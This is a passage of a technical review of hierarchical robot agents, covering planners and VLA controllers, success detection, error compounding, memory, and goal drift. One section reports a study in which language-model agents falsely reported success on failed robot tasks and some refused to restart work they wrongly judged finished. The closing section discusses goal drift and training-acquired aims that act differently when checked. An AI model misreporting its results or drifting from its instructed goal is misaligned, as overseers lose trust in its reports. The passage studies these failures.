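The best hierarchy's simulated results are higher than we should expect on a real robot. Its scene descriptions and success detector used the simulator's record of which objects were touching, and its planner had notes from ten earlier runs of the same task. The naive hierarchy had none of this help, so its lead over the flat VLA on long tasks (41% to 25%) is cleaner evidence that adding a planner helps.

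The real robot had to put fruits on plates of matching colour, and the best hierarchy used only camera images. With only five trials of three fruits each, luck could easily explain the gap between 12 and 9, but less easily the gap between 12 and 3.

The ranking also held with other models. With Qwen3-VL as the planner and a VLA from the π family as the controller, the best hierarchy completed 84% of trials, the naive one 70% and the flat VLA 43%. Each of the three tasks in these tests was a request for two objects described indirectly, such as the condiment for a hot dog.

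Most of the "long" tasks required moving only two objects, all within two minutes, so the study cannot show whether a planner keeps following its instruction over hundreds of decisions.

### Which parts of the hierarchy mattered

The researchers changed one part of the agent at a time to find out where the improvement came from. Their default agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking (written reasoning before each answer), a 3-billion-parameter VLA, an eight-second timer, descriptions that included contact information, and a record of the last three steps.

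| Change to the default agent | Short | Long | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Planner: Flash without thinking | 72.6% | 47.0% | 71.8% |
| Planner: Flash-Lite, a smaller model, without thinking | 70.5% | 48.7% | 58.5% |
| Planner: Flash-Lite with thinking | 74.4% | 58.2% | 75.2% |
| Planner: Pro, a larger model, with thinking | 70.1% | 53.1% | 74.4% |
| Controller: 1 billion parameters | 63.4% | 41.3% | 66.9% |
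| Controller: 1 billion, with extra training in the test simulator | 54.6% | 7.5% | 43.0% |
| Termination: success detector | 74.7% | 57.4% | 80.9% |
| Termination: planner predicts how long the subgoal will take | 72.2% | 43.5% | 72.3% |
| Description: images only | 67.6% | 38.8% | 69.2% |
| Description: images and plain text | 67.9% | 35.7% | 62.8% |
| Description: images and text based on object boxes | 73.9% | 47.9% | 68.5% |
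| Memory: summary of the last step | 74.6% | 52.6% | 72.8% |
| Memory: summary of the current run | 71.7% | 50.1% | 75.7% |
| Memory: summary of ten earlier runs | 79.5% | 60.0% | 80.3% |

Thinking helped in every category, and it helped the smallest planner most, by 17 points on reasoning tasks. With thinking enabled, planner size made little difference. Qwen3-VL planners with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters also scored similarly, at 76%, 71% and 73%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the tasks required no more knowledge than small models have, and that a larger planner might help with something unfamiliar, such as a new coffee machine. That seems plausible, since even a small model is likely to know that a lime is sour.

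The controller's size mattered more, and its steerability mattered most. Training the VLA further in the test simulator cut success on long tasks from 41.3% to 7.5%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to the VLA no longer handling small changes in wording. In a second experiment that supports this explanation, training π0.5 further on a single instruction cut success from 73% to 32%. Tuning a VLA for one job may therefore leave it unable to follow a planner's instructions.

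The choice of termination condition hardly affected performance on short tasks, which need little switching between subgoals. On the other tasks, the success detector did best. Asking the planner to predict the duration did worst on long tasks, probably because the number of attempts a VLA needs varies. For timers, Hu and colleagues recommend intervals of four to eight seconds. Longer intervals led to timeouts, and shorter ones required more planner calls for a small gain.

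Randomly corrupting 10% of the success detector's answers did not reduce performance. At higher rates, false reports of success did the most damage, because the planner moved on from work the robot had not finished. Missed successes did less harm because the errors in this test were independent, so the next check usually corrected them. But a real detector that misses a success because of a bad camera angle may keep missing it.

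Scene descriptions helped only if they contained reliable spatial information. Asking a VLM to describe the picture lowered success on long tasks and reasoning tasks. When the VLM first drew a box around each object, success on long tasks was nine points higher than with images alone, but reasoning tasks did not improve. Contact information helped even more. It is hard to see in an image whether the gripper is touching an object, but a touch sensor could detect this on a real robot.

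The findings on memory are less secure because the paper gives two long-task scores for the same default agent. The score is 52.4% in most comparisons but 58.2% in the one that varies how many steps the agent keeps in its record. Notes from earlier runs added almost eight points on long tasks if the baseline is 52.4%, but less than two if it is 58.2%. They also added nearly eight points on reasoning tasks, and that gain does not depend on which long-task score is used. Keeping one, three or five steps, or the whole run, in the record made almost no difference.

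That last result probably reflects the tasks, in which everything the planner needed was visible on the table. In cooking, some of what it needs is not visible. *τ0-VLA* (Cai, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested a hierarchical system on making tomato and egg stir-fry. VLAs that received the whole instruction tended to add salt repeatedly or leave it out, because salt barely changes how the food looks. The hierarchical system avoided these errors by recording that it had seasoned the dish.

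### When a planner gets in the way

Anthropic's experiments seem to contradict these results, because there a supervising model made a competent VLA worse. A rough calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose a controller completes 90% of its subgoals, the planner picks the right subgoal 97% of the time, and nobody retries a failure. Each step then succeeds with a probability of

0.90 × 0.97 = 0.873

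On a task with one subgoal, adding the planner lowers success from 90% to 87.3%. On a task with four subgoals, the planner and VLA together succeed in 0.873⁴ ≈ 58% of runs. That is a good result if the VLA follows long instructions poorly and would succeed in only 25% of runs alone.

The short tasks in Hu and colleagues' study fit this pattern, since the naive hierarchy did no better on them than the flat VLA. Anthropic's kitchen tasks were also ones the VLA could already do. The supervising model there could overwrite individual movements, so it could hurt performance in more ways than a planner that only sends instructions in words.

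Whether a planner helps depends less on the number of steps than on whether the controller has already learned the sequence. In *τ0-VLA*, making milk tea took 13 steps, but the robot succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and completed over 91% of the work with or without the planner. The controller had learned the order from demonstrations of each task, and most failures came from handling the lid or the straw, which planning could not fix.

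*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, reports a similar contrast. Its VLA can replace a bin bag when told only to take out the trash, a task in its training data, but it needed detailed instructions for each step to toast a bagel, a task not in that data.

Hu and colleagues accept that a perfect VLA, able to carry out any instruction, would not need a planner, but they think a VLA that is nearly perfect at short commands is more realistic. They imitated such a VLA with a scripted controller that used the simulator's information. The full hierarchy then completed about 95% of a set of difficult long tasks, while removing parts such as the description or the memory could reduce success to almost zero. These results suggest that planning errors determine success once execution is no longer the weak point, although the script was probably less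 forgiving than a future VLA would be, because it did nothing when it could not parse a command.

### How current systems divide the work

The main commercial and research systems share the basic loop but differ in what the planner sends and when it sends it.

| System | Planner | What the controller receives | When the subgoal changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics 2 and ER 2 | A separate VLM that calls the VLA as a tool | An instruction in words | When the planner judges from video that a step has finished or failed |
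| π0.5 | A high-level model that predicts the next subtask | A subtask in words | When new images call for a different one |
| π0.7 | A high-level policy with the same architecture as the controller | The task, the subtask and often pictures of the desired result | When the planner writes a new subtask; pictures also change every four seconds |
| τ0-VLA | A VLM that can search through alternatives | A subtask in words | When the planner, which runs alongside the controller, writes a new one |

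Google DeepMind keeps its planner and controller as separate products. Its planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, can direct any VLA and can also call a navigation program or a web search. Hansen and Xu report that it plans the next step while the robot is still moving, which avoids pauses between steps. Google tested it with a VLA on a real robot, a VLA in simulation, and a person operating the robot remotely. The person is a useful control because a skilled operator avoids most failures caused by clumsy execution. ER 2 beat its predecessor in all three set-ups. Parada says the resulting tasks last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

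In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a VLA. The product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, describes it as able to control a whole humanoid, including its balance and hands with 22 powered or movable joints. EconoTimes reports in *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) that, in a trial with Mercedes-Benz, the VLA moved the arms and hands of a humanoid called Apollo 2 while an ER model kept track of the workflow. The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the production line needed.

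Google reported a 96% success rate for that trial. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 points out in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that the company did not disclose the number or length of the trials. If a success means one bracket handled correctly, an order of ten would come out right only about 66% of the time.

Physical Intelligence's π0.7 gives its controller images as well as text, because a command like "open the fridge door" does not specify how to grip the handle. An image generator with 14 billion parameters generates images of what the cameras should see once the step has succeeded. The controller, a VLA with about 5 billion parameters, receives these images together with the overall task and the current subtask. It plans 50 movements at a time but carries out only the first 15 or 25 before observing the scene again and replanning. On robots that run at 50 commands a second, this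 happens every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

The controller sees the whole task as well as the subtask, so it receives part of the original goal directly. Ai and colleagues also tested how well it followed instructions that contradicted its training data, in which robots clearing tables always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When told to do the reverse, π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and π0.6, which were more likely to repeat the trained behaviour. The pictures further improved performance on unusual requests, such as one for an object the speaker would use to eat soup.

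A person can also act as π0.7's planner. In one example, someone talked the robot through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. The researchers could then train the high-level policy on the record of that coaching to give the instructions itself. Teaching a new task this way takes little effort because nobody has to move the robot's arms.

Helix, from the humanoid maker Figure, returns control to its planner on a fixed timer, according to Hu and colleagues. *Critic in the Loop* (2026) argues that switching at a fixed frequency makes robots rigid and severely limits their performance. Results from Hu and colleagues support a milder criticism. Their eight-second timer scored five points lower on long tasks and eight points lower on reasoning tasks than a detector that had access to the simulator.

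### The case for a single model

Some researchers prefer a single model that both reasons and acts, so that no information is lost between planner and controller. RT-2 was an early example, and Qin and colleagues name OneTwoVLA and Gemini Robotics 1.5 among later systems that combine reasoning with generating movements. A separate planner might detect that a mug has a cracked handle and still output only "pick up the mug". A single model can account for the crack when choosing a grip, and it still has access to the person's full instruction, including any limits, as it moves.

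The usual objection is that training on robot movements damages the reasoning the model learned from the web. *HiVLA* (Yang et al., 2026) calls this damage severe when the robot data are narrow, and separates planning from control to avoid it. Knowledge insulation, which π0.7 and τ0-VLA both use for at least part of their training, can reduce the damage within one model. A small network learns the movements from the language model's internal state, and the training procedure blocks its gradients from reaching the language model. Both systems still use a high-level planner, though, so insulation has not settled whether planning and control should be separated.

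GPT-6 Astra's results also support using a single model. It had no task-specific robot training that could have harmed its reasoning, yet it beat the trained policies on RoboDojo, where π0.5 scored 6.91%, less than a third of Astra's score. This comparison also exposes a weakness in the evidence for hierarchies. Hu and colleagues' flat VLA had 3 billion parameters, while their hierarchical agents combined that VLA with a Gemini model. Some of the hierarchical agents' advantage may come from having a capable reasoning model rather than from keeping it separate. Because Astra answers slowly, using such a model as a separate planner is the practical choice on most robots for now.

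### Planning with a learned world model

A world model predicts how a robot's action will change a scene. Supporters of world models argue that language models choose subgoals that sound right without working out the physical result. If the robot puts the lid on a cup before pouring in the tea, a planner without a world model detects the mistake only after the cup is sealed.

Robots can plan this way without a language model. Qin and colleagues describe two systems, DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC, that receive a picture of the goal. The systems predict the visual effect of possible movement sequences, search for one that leads to the pictured goal, and repeat the process as the robot moves. Other systems generate a video of the task being done successfully and use a second network to infer the movements that would produce it. This fails if the video shows something impossible or the second network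 cannot translate it into movements for the particular robot.

The strongest argument for world models is that they can learn physical regularities from video, which is far more plentiful than robot data, and can reject a harmful step before the agent acts. Their main weakness is understanding the request. Some requests are hard to express as images, since users rarely have a photograph of their own desk tidied, and an instruction such as "throw nothing away" is difficult to show in a picture. Feng and colleagues conclude that world models struggle with open-ended reasoning and with dividing tasks into steps, while language models neglect physical constraints, and they expect the two to be combined.

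*τ0-VLA* is a working example of the combination. Its planner normally writes a subtask and sends it straight to the controller. When the probabilities of the planner's own words suggest that it is unsure, the system searches first:

1. The planner proposes N possible subtasks.
2. For each one, a world model draws what the head camera would show once the robot had finished it.
3. A value model compares the picture with the overall task and gives a score from 0.05 (clearly wrong) to 0.95 (clearly correct).
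4. The software keeps the B best options and repeats the process from their imagined pictures, up to a depth of D steps. It adds up the scores along each path.
5. A final model reads the surviving paths and writes the subtask for the controller. It may choose something that none of them proposed.

In the milk tea example, "pour the tea" might score 0.95 and "put the lid on" 0.05, so the robot would leave the lid alone. SayCan's value function could have rated both steps highly, since either would succeed at that moment. The world model accounts for later consequences, but it learned from the start and end of subtasks, so it predicts what a completed subtask would look like without estimating how likely the controller is to complete it.

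A search with N proposals, B survivors and a depth of D needs up to N + (D − 1) × B × N imagined pictures. With three proposals, two survivors and a depth of three, one decision can need 3 + 2 × 2 × 3 = 15 pictures, so the system searches only when its uncertainty is high.

With the search turned on, success at making milk tea rose from 5 to 7 trials out of 10, a difference that could be due to chance. Cai and colleagues also report that searching made the planner better at predicting the correct next subtask, including in situations unlike its training data.

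π0.7 uses its image generator at a different point. It draws a picture after the planner has chosen the subtask, to show the controller how the result should look, whereas τ0-VLA draws pictures beforehand to decide which subtask to choose. Only τ0-VLA's method can catch a bad plan, and only if the mistake would be visible. A picture of the pan would look much the same with or without a second helping of salt, so the system still depends on its written record for that.

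## Checking progress, recovering from errors and remembering

τ0-VLA's written record kept it from salting a dish twice. The same record would have left the dish unsalted if the robot had noted "salt added" after missing the pan. Small errors like this can ruin a long task even when the goal never changes and every subgoal is sensible.

### How errors add up

Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then

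success = pⁿ

With p = 0.99 and n = 200, this is only 13%. Now suppose the robot checks every step, catches 90% of its errors and repairs 90% of those it catches. It fixes 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of errors, which leaves an error rate of 0.01 × 0.19 = 0.0019 per step, and

success = 0.9981²⁰⁰ ≈ 68%

Over 750 decisions, the number JustRUA would make in ten minutes of movement, the same checks raise success from about 0.05% to 24%.

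Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the longest task H that an agent completes with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that completes each step with 99% reliability has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% reliability, it has the same chance of finishing a task of about 693 steps. This tenfold increase in task length comes from an improvement of less than one percentage point, which would barely show up in a test of single steps.

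### When one error leads to another

The formula assumes that errors are independent, and Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task. They gave models a dictionary that linked five-letter words to whole numbers. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on, so p was not constant.

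To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns. When every earlier answer was correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat below its starting level, which they attribute to the length of the context. Inserting wrong answers lowered accuracy further, and the more they inserted, the more it fell. They call this effect self-conditioning. A likely explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and a text full of mistakes probably continues with more. Very large models remained accurate in long contexts, but earlier mistakes still lowered their accuracy.

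Self-conditioning makes long tasks much harder than they would be at a constant error rate. With a constant 1% error rate per step, the chance of succeeding at a 200-step task is 13%. If the rate climbs steadily from 1% to 3% over those steps, the chance drops to about 2%.

Written reasoning seems to solve much of the problem. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering were just as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong. But the task was artificial, and agents in more realistic settings show similar patterns. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures from ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and judged that about 48% resembled self-conditioning. They caution that judging whether a step in such tasks was correct is often subjective.

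Telling models to recheck their totals gave mixed results, partly because they made new mistakes while rechecking. Deleting older turns worked better, and was safe because the latest total contained everything the model needed. A robot, however, may need to remember what it saw in a cupboard an hour ago. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, also concludes that self-correction is unreliable without outside feedback.

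For robots, the formula can also be too pessimistic, because many physical errors can be corrected. A robot that drops a banana beside the bowl can pick it up again if it notices the mistake.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed how far checking can go when a task suits it. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. MAKER makes each move as follows:

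1. A new call to the language model receives the overall strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move. It outputs one move and the resulting positions.
2. Software discards any answer that is too long or wrongly formatted, because such answers often come from confused reasoning.
3. The software repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. The researchers used k = 3.
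4. The winning positions go to the next call.

If the correct answer competes with a single wrong one, the vote picks the correct answer with probability

P = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a million steps. A 200-step task would succeed 99.98% of the time, and the full puzzle about 34% of the time. Requiring a lead of four votes would raise the success rate on the full puzzle to about 99%. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, which was more reliable than the model in this example and completed the whole puzzle without an error.

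This was possible because the researchers supplied the strategy, text described the disks exactly, and each call began without a history of earlier mistakes. Errors were also nearly independent. In two runs over the same 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong both times, although one step in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting.

A robot could use voting to choose its next subgoal, but not to determine whether its fingers will hold a cup. Each attempt changes the scene, so the robot has to observe the result of its action.

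### Detecting success and failure

Success detection compares some evidence about the result with what the subgoal required. The choice of evidence determines which failures the robot can notice.

| What the software compares | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The program's status with "no errors" | A crash or an unreachable position | A switch that the arm touched but did not move |
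| Gripper width or force with the expected value | A grasp that closed on nothing | A firm grip on the wrong object |
| The final image with the subgoal | A mug left beside the shelf | A plug that is a millimetre short of fully in |
| Video of the attempt with the subgoal | A slip or spill along the way | Contact hidden behind the gripper |

The first check, whether a program ran without errors, is the easiest and the weakest. *V-CAGE* (Liu, Wang and Ye, 2026) calls a program that runs without errors but misses its goal a "silent failure". It generates training data for robots in simulation and has a VLM check an image after each subtask. Policies trained on the checked data succeeded in 64.58% of trials, compared with 46.86% for policies trained on data that only had to run without errors. The checked data also came from better-arranged scenes, so the VLM accounts for only part of the gain.

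Controllers can make a similar mistake. *ReViP* (2026) describes VLAs that carry on as if a step had worked when the camera clearly shows it failed, because they rely too heavily on readings of the robot's own position.

A detector can miss a failure or raise a false alarm. *Guardian* (2025) presents a VLM trained to detect failures, which correctly identified 76% of failed attempts and 91% of successful ones. If a robot with these detection rates carries out 200 steps, each 99% reliable, two steps will fail on average. The robot will catch about 1.5 of those failures and raise about 18 false alarms on the 198 steps that worked. If it repairs 90% of the failures it catches, it will complete the task 53% of the time, assuming the false alarms do no harm. Repositioning a mug that is already in place only wastes a few seconds, but refilling a full cup causes a spill.

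Guardian caught 96% of failures in which the robot made no progress, but only 61% of those in which the right object ended up in the wrong place or state.

Detectors do worse on recordings from unfamiliar sources. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 attempts collected from 14 public sources. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model identifies correctly, so a model that always answers "success" scores 0.5. Guardian's rates on its own tests correspond to about 0.84, but it scored 0.63 on FailBench. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, and all but the very small general-purpose models beat every specialised detector.

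A high score on a single robot should therefore carry limited weight. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a new detector that reaches a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on 268 unseen recordings of one model of robot arm and takes only about a quarter of a second per attempt. This is useful to someone who owns that arm, but it does not show how well the detector would work on another robot.

The models in FailBench did well when they could judge the outcome by which object had moved. When the outcome depended on contact, as in assembling small parts, none scored above 0.60. They also tended to judge ambiguous cases as successes, and more reasoning did not correct this. This is bad for a planner because false reports of success did the most damage in the tests by Hu and colleagues.

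Voting worked very well in MAKER but barely helped here. A majority vote of the three best detectors cost about three times as much as the best one alone and scored 0.78 rather than 0.76. Cropping the images to the part that showed the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's score by 2.3 points. For detecting contact, a force sensor seems more promising than voting or cropping, but Navasardyan and colleagues tested only images and video. They also did not test the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

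### Tracking progress during a step

A robot that checks for success only at the end of a step may continue for a minute after an attempt has failed in the first second. Progress tracking estimates, while the robot is still moving, how much of the work is done. Hansen and Xu tested Gemini Robotics ER 2 by having it assign video frames to one of five levels, from 0–20% complete to 80–100%. It chose the right level 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and did better than the other models in Google's comparison. Near misses and large errors count equally in this score, so it gives only a rough idea of how useful the estimates are.

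Google also tested whether ER 2 could find the moment when something happens in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. The model was 91.3% accurate, and its answers were off by 0.96 seconds on average. If coffee flows at 50 millilitres a second, that error amounts to 48 millilitres, which could overfill a small cup. The same error would matter much less for deciding when to stop wiping a table.

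Progress is hard to judge from a single image, partly because the same view can occur at different stages. A closed dishwasher may mean the robot has not started or has finished, and an estimate of 50% would be wrong in both cases. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) tested 14 VLMs on estimating progress from a single image and found their estimates unreliable and sensitive to the camera's viewpoint. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) uses earlier images as well. Its model predicts how likely each level of progress is, then selects one of the likely levels instead of averaging them.

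### Retrying, replanning or asking

Once a robot detects a failure, retrying is the natural first response if the scene is unchanged and a second attempt can do no harm. But repeated failures suggest that something else is wrong. Suppose a grasp works 80% of the time on an ordinary mug and never on a mug that is stuck to the counter, and 5% of mugs are stuck. After one failed grasp, the chance that this mug is stuck is

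0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 21%

After two failures it is 57%, and after three it is 87%. One retry is reasonable, but after two failures the robot should probably look more closely or try something else.

If the failure has changed the scene, such as when a mug has rolled under the table, the robot needs a new plan, but it can keep the work it has already finished. Hansen and Xu say that one use of progress estimates is to let ER 2 retry a failed step without restarting the whole job.

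If a wrong guess would matter, the robot should ask, just as it should when an instruction is unclear. For example, it should ask when it cannot tell whether it has already fed the cat.

### An agent that reported its own success

Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026), in *From Language to Action*, tested what happens when a language model both runs a robot and judges the result. Their simulated robot had wheels and one arm, and worked in a kitchen and a living room. The model received descriptions in text, taken directly from the simulator, and acted by calling eight tools:

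- Four tools let it look around, move to a location, grab an object and place an object. Each reported whether it had worked.
- Two let it write to a scratchpad and read it back.
- One ended the task and saved a report containing the task description, the model's own verdict of success or failure, and a summary of its actions.
- One searched these reports for tasks with similar descriptions.

In the first task, the robot had to put a mug, a box and a cube on a set of shelves. In the second, it had to swap the mug and the cube. It could hold only one object at a time, so it first had to put one of them somewhere temporary. The second task began only if the first had succeeded. The researchers used the simulator's record to check whether each task had really succeeded.

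| Model | Placing: success | Placing: trials | Swapping: success | Swapping: trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 100% | 18 | 100% | 16 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% | 311 | 75.5% | 306 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 80% | 400 | 66.2% | 320 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 84 | 44.4% | 81 |

Claude's perfect score comes from only 16 swaps, so its true failure rate could be as high as about 17%. Claude also took 30 to 150 seconds per request. DeepSeek and Qwen ran in compressed versions, which may have lowered their scores.

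The other three models all reported success in some trials that had failed. DeepSeek did so for every failed swap, about 75 in all. Some sequences also remained incomplete because a model treated the second task as already done and refused to start it. The researchers counted this as a failure if the model still refused after ten requests.

The models made these mistakes even though the simulation removed most physical difficulties. Objects attached to the arm once it came close enough, so it did not need to grip them, and the tools reported their own failures. The models often recovered from such failures without help, for example when a shelf was already full. But the software kept no separate list of where everything was, so the models had to work this out from the text. The models date from 2025, and the objects always started in the same places, so the percentages are a poor guide to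 how current models would do in a real home.

The saved reports had little clear effect on success. With up to three reports available, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek improved slightly, while Qwen got better at placing and worse at swapping. Shaji and colleagues suspect that false verdicts were the reason, since a failed swap saved as a success becomes a bad example for the next attempt. The reports did generally reduce the number of tool calls. For instance, they could help the robot avoid trying again to put the television on the shelf, which several models attempted when told to put away "all the objects".

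The researchers propose having a person or a separate model check each verdict before the software saves it. This seems sensible, though the FailBench results suggest that a separate model would also make mistakes.

### What to store and when to look it up

The scratchpad corresponds to working memory, which holds what the agent needs for the current task, including the model's context and any notes. The saved reports correspond to episodic memory, which holds records of past events that the agent can search later. Chen and colleagues point out that researchers often confuse long-term memory with a long context. A model that can read a million words may still have no record of the day before. If software stores the right notes, even a model with a short context can manage a long task.

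Robots had memory long before they had language models. *When Multi-Robot Systems Meet Agentic AI* (2026) traces this memory back to navigation maps, to which researchers later added object names, relations and times. *Learning to Forget* (2026) describes how records of events moved from log files and databases to text written by language models, which people can read and correct.

For the robot loading mugs into a dishwasher, a useful record might look like this:

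```
task:       put the mugs in the dishwasher
done:       left mug in lower rack      (camera check, 14:02)
failed:     upper rack will not slide   (tried twice, 14:03)
last seen:  right mug by the sink       (14:01)
```

Each entry includes a time and, where possible, the evidence for it, so the model can give a camera check more weight than its own assumption. The failed attempt is worth storing because a photograph would not show that the rack is stuck.

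In *EmbodiedMemory-Bench*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that agents often lose this sort of information. They examined 100 failed runs by two models on simulated household tasks. In 35 the agent forgot something it had seen, in 31 it did not record what a failed or successful action revealed, in 18 it overlooked a change, and in 7 it did not apply a lesson from earlier tasks.

The researchers then built 2,554 test episodes around these four problems. Each episode gives the agent a history of events in a simulated home, then a task that depends on that history. The table shows success rates when models received the full history as text with only the latest image, and when one of the models used the researchers' own memory system.

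| What the agent must remember | Gemini 3 Flash, text history | GPT-5.4-mini, text history | GPT-5.4-mini, memory system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it saw an object | 67.0% | 55.1% | 71.2% |
| Where an object is after a move | 53.9% | 25.8% | 58.1% |
| Which action failed, such as opening a locked drawer | 60.5% | 19.0% | 44.1% |
| A rule learned from earlier corrections | 75.4% | 41.4% | 62.1% |
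| Average | 64.2% | 35.3% | 58.9% |

The memory system has three parts. Spatial memory stores the latest known location and state of each object, event memory stores actions and their results in order, and scene memory links objects to rooms, so that the agent does not confuse the kitchen mug with the bedroom mug. Removing any one part lowered performance by 11 to 12 points on average. Without event memory, success on the tasks with failed actions fell from 44.1% to 27.4%.

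Adding a memory system does not always help. Three of the four existing systems that Liang and colleagues tested did worse than the plain text history. The fourth, TeleMem, scored highest of all at tracking moved objects (72.0%) but scored 4.2% when the agent had to remember a failed action.

Giving the model as many old images as would fit did not work either. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on a sample of 800 episodes fell from 36.6% to 26.2%, and each step took 39.1 seconds instead of 4.1. In JustRUA, by contrast, keeping every image was part of a change that helped GPT-6 Astra. The length of the record hardly mattered in Hu and colleagues' tasks, where nothing important was hidden.

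An agent also has to look up its records at the right time. The agent in the study by Shaji and colleagues searched by task description. If it had learned while putting away scissors that the top drawer was locked, it might not find that record when asked to fetch a pen. It would be more likely to find it by searching again, this time for the drawer, before opening it. The Li Auto system described in *ME-Brain-1.0* (2026) keeps separate records of recent movements, key events in a task and general lessons from many tasks, so that the planner can look up a lesson without reading through every movement.

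### Records that go out of date

A record that is correct when the robot writes it can later become outdated. Liang and colleagues sampled 400 failures and found that 61.3% began when the model acted on a belief that its own history contradicted. In one example, a book moves from a bed to a box and then to a desk, and the agent goes back to the bed. The record included the later location, but the agent did not use it to replace the earlier one.

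*HoloAgent-0* (2026) updates its memory when the robot sees something that conflicts with a record, when it moves an object itself, or when a person corrects it. These events cover most changes the robot can know about, but the memory isn't updated when someone moves a mug while the robot is in another room.

For such changes, the age of a record gives some guidance. If people move an object at random, once every T hours on average, the chance that nobody has moved it after t hours is

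e^(−t/T)

If people move a mug every four hours on average, a two-hour-old record of its location has about a 61% chance of still being right. The robot should look before promising to bring that mug, but it can rely on a record of where the fridge is. Looking again takes time, so it makes most sense when a wrong location would waste a long trip or lead to a mistake the robot cannot undo.

Qin and colleagues note that keeping every record makes memory slow to search, while deleting records too early loses information that the robot may still need. They describe one system, Mimir, that stores task progress separately from the state of the world, so the software can replace an old location without losing the fact that a step is finished.

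### One model with two kinds of memory

The same model can perform very differently depending on how the system carries information forward. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two set-ups on turn-based games without instructions, where the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In the standard set-up, the model carried forward only the notes it wrote. In the other, the software preserved the model's internal reasoning between turns and used context compaction, which replaces a long record with a shorter summary.

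GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7% with its own notes and 99.9% with preserved reasoning and compaction. Those two scores come from different settings for reasoning effort, but the gap was large at every setting:

| Reasoning effort | Notes the model chose to keep | Preserved reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

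With better memory, the model scored higher at its lowest effort than at maximum effort with notes alone. The 99.9% result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% result. The second set-up changed several things at once, so the scores don't separate the effect of preserving the model's reasoning from the effect of keeping more of the conversation.

A robot may gain much less from the same change. ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed rules and goals, unlike the real world. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a rule the model has correctly worked out remains true. The game also pauses between moves and shows the model the result of each one, with no blurred images or slipping grippers. In a home, the preserved record would include mistaken observations and outdated locations. Better memory would help a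 robot find objects it had seen earlier, but it would still have to look again to learn whether someone had moved them.

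## Keeping to the instructed goal over a long run

A robot that loses a mug's location from its memory wastes a trip, but one that loses part of its instruction may perform each step well and still spend the afternoon on the wrong task. Suppose someone says "Tidy the room, but leave the papers on the windowsill alone" and goes out. Two hours and several hundred decisions later, the papers are in the recycling bin. The right repair depends on the cause, which the owner can't tell from the result.

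### Four explanations for the same mistake

| Explanation | What happened | What repeating the instruction would do |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | The model took "papers" to mean newspapers from the start | Nothing, unless the owner rephrases it |
| Goal drift | The model applied the exception for an hour and then stopped | Probably restore the exception for a while |
| An aim acquired in training | Training had rewarded surfaces that look clear, and this aim outweighed the exception | Perhaps help only where the model expects a check |
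| Inability | The model planned to spare the papers, but the arm swept them off the sill | Nothing |

Misreading results from unclear instructions, and the robot can prevent some of it by asking for clarification. Goal drift is a gradual or sudden departure from the goal the agent received. An agent that is unable to do the task may still keep its goal, but its failure looks the same as drift if a test scores only the final state of the room. Experiments on drift therefore need a task that the agent can do and some way to see which goal each action serves.

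### Goal drift in a simulated investment fund

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, designed such an experiment. The agent manages the portfolio of Apex Capital, an imaginary firm. The system prompt, the text a model receives before everything else, gives the agent its goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each step is one quarter, in which the agent gets new share prices and trades shares with simulated tools. One group of stocks serves the emissions goal and another serves profit, so the agent's purchases show which goal it is pursuing.

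The first test put the agent under pressure for 30 quarters. Stakeholders emailed complaints about the fund's direction, news articles described successful rivals, and colleagues asked distracting technical questions. Once the agent had begun to drift, news articles praised the new direction. No message ordered it to change its goal.

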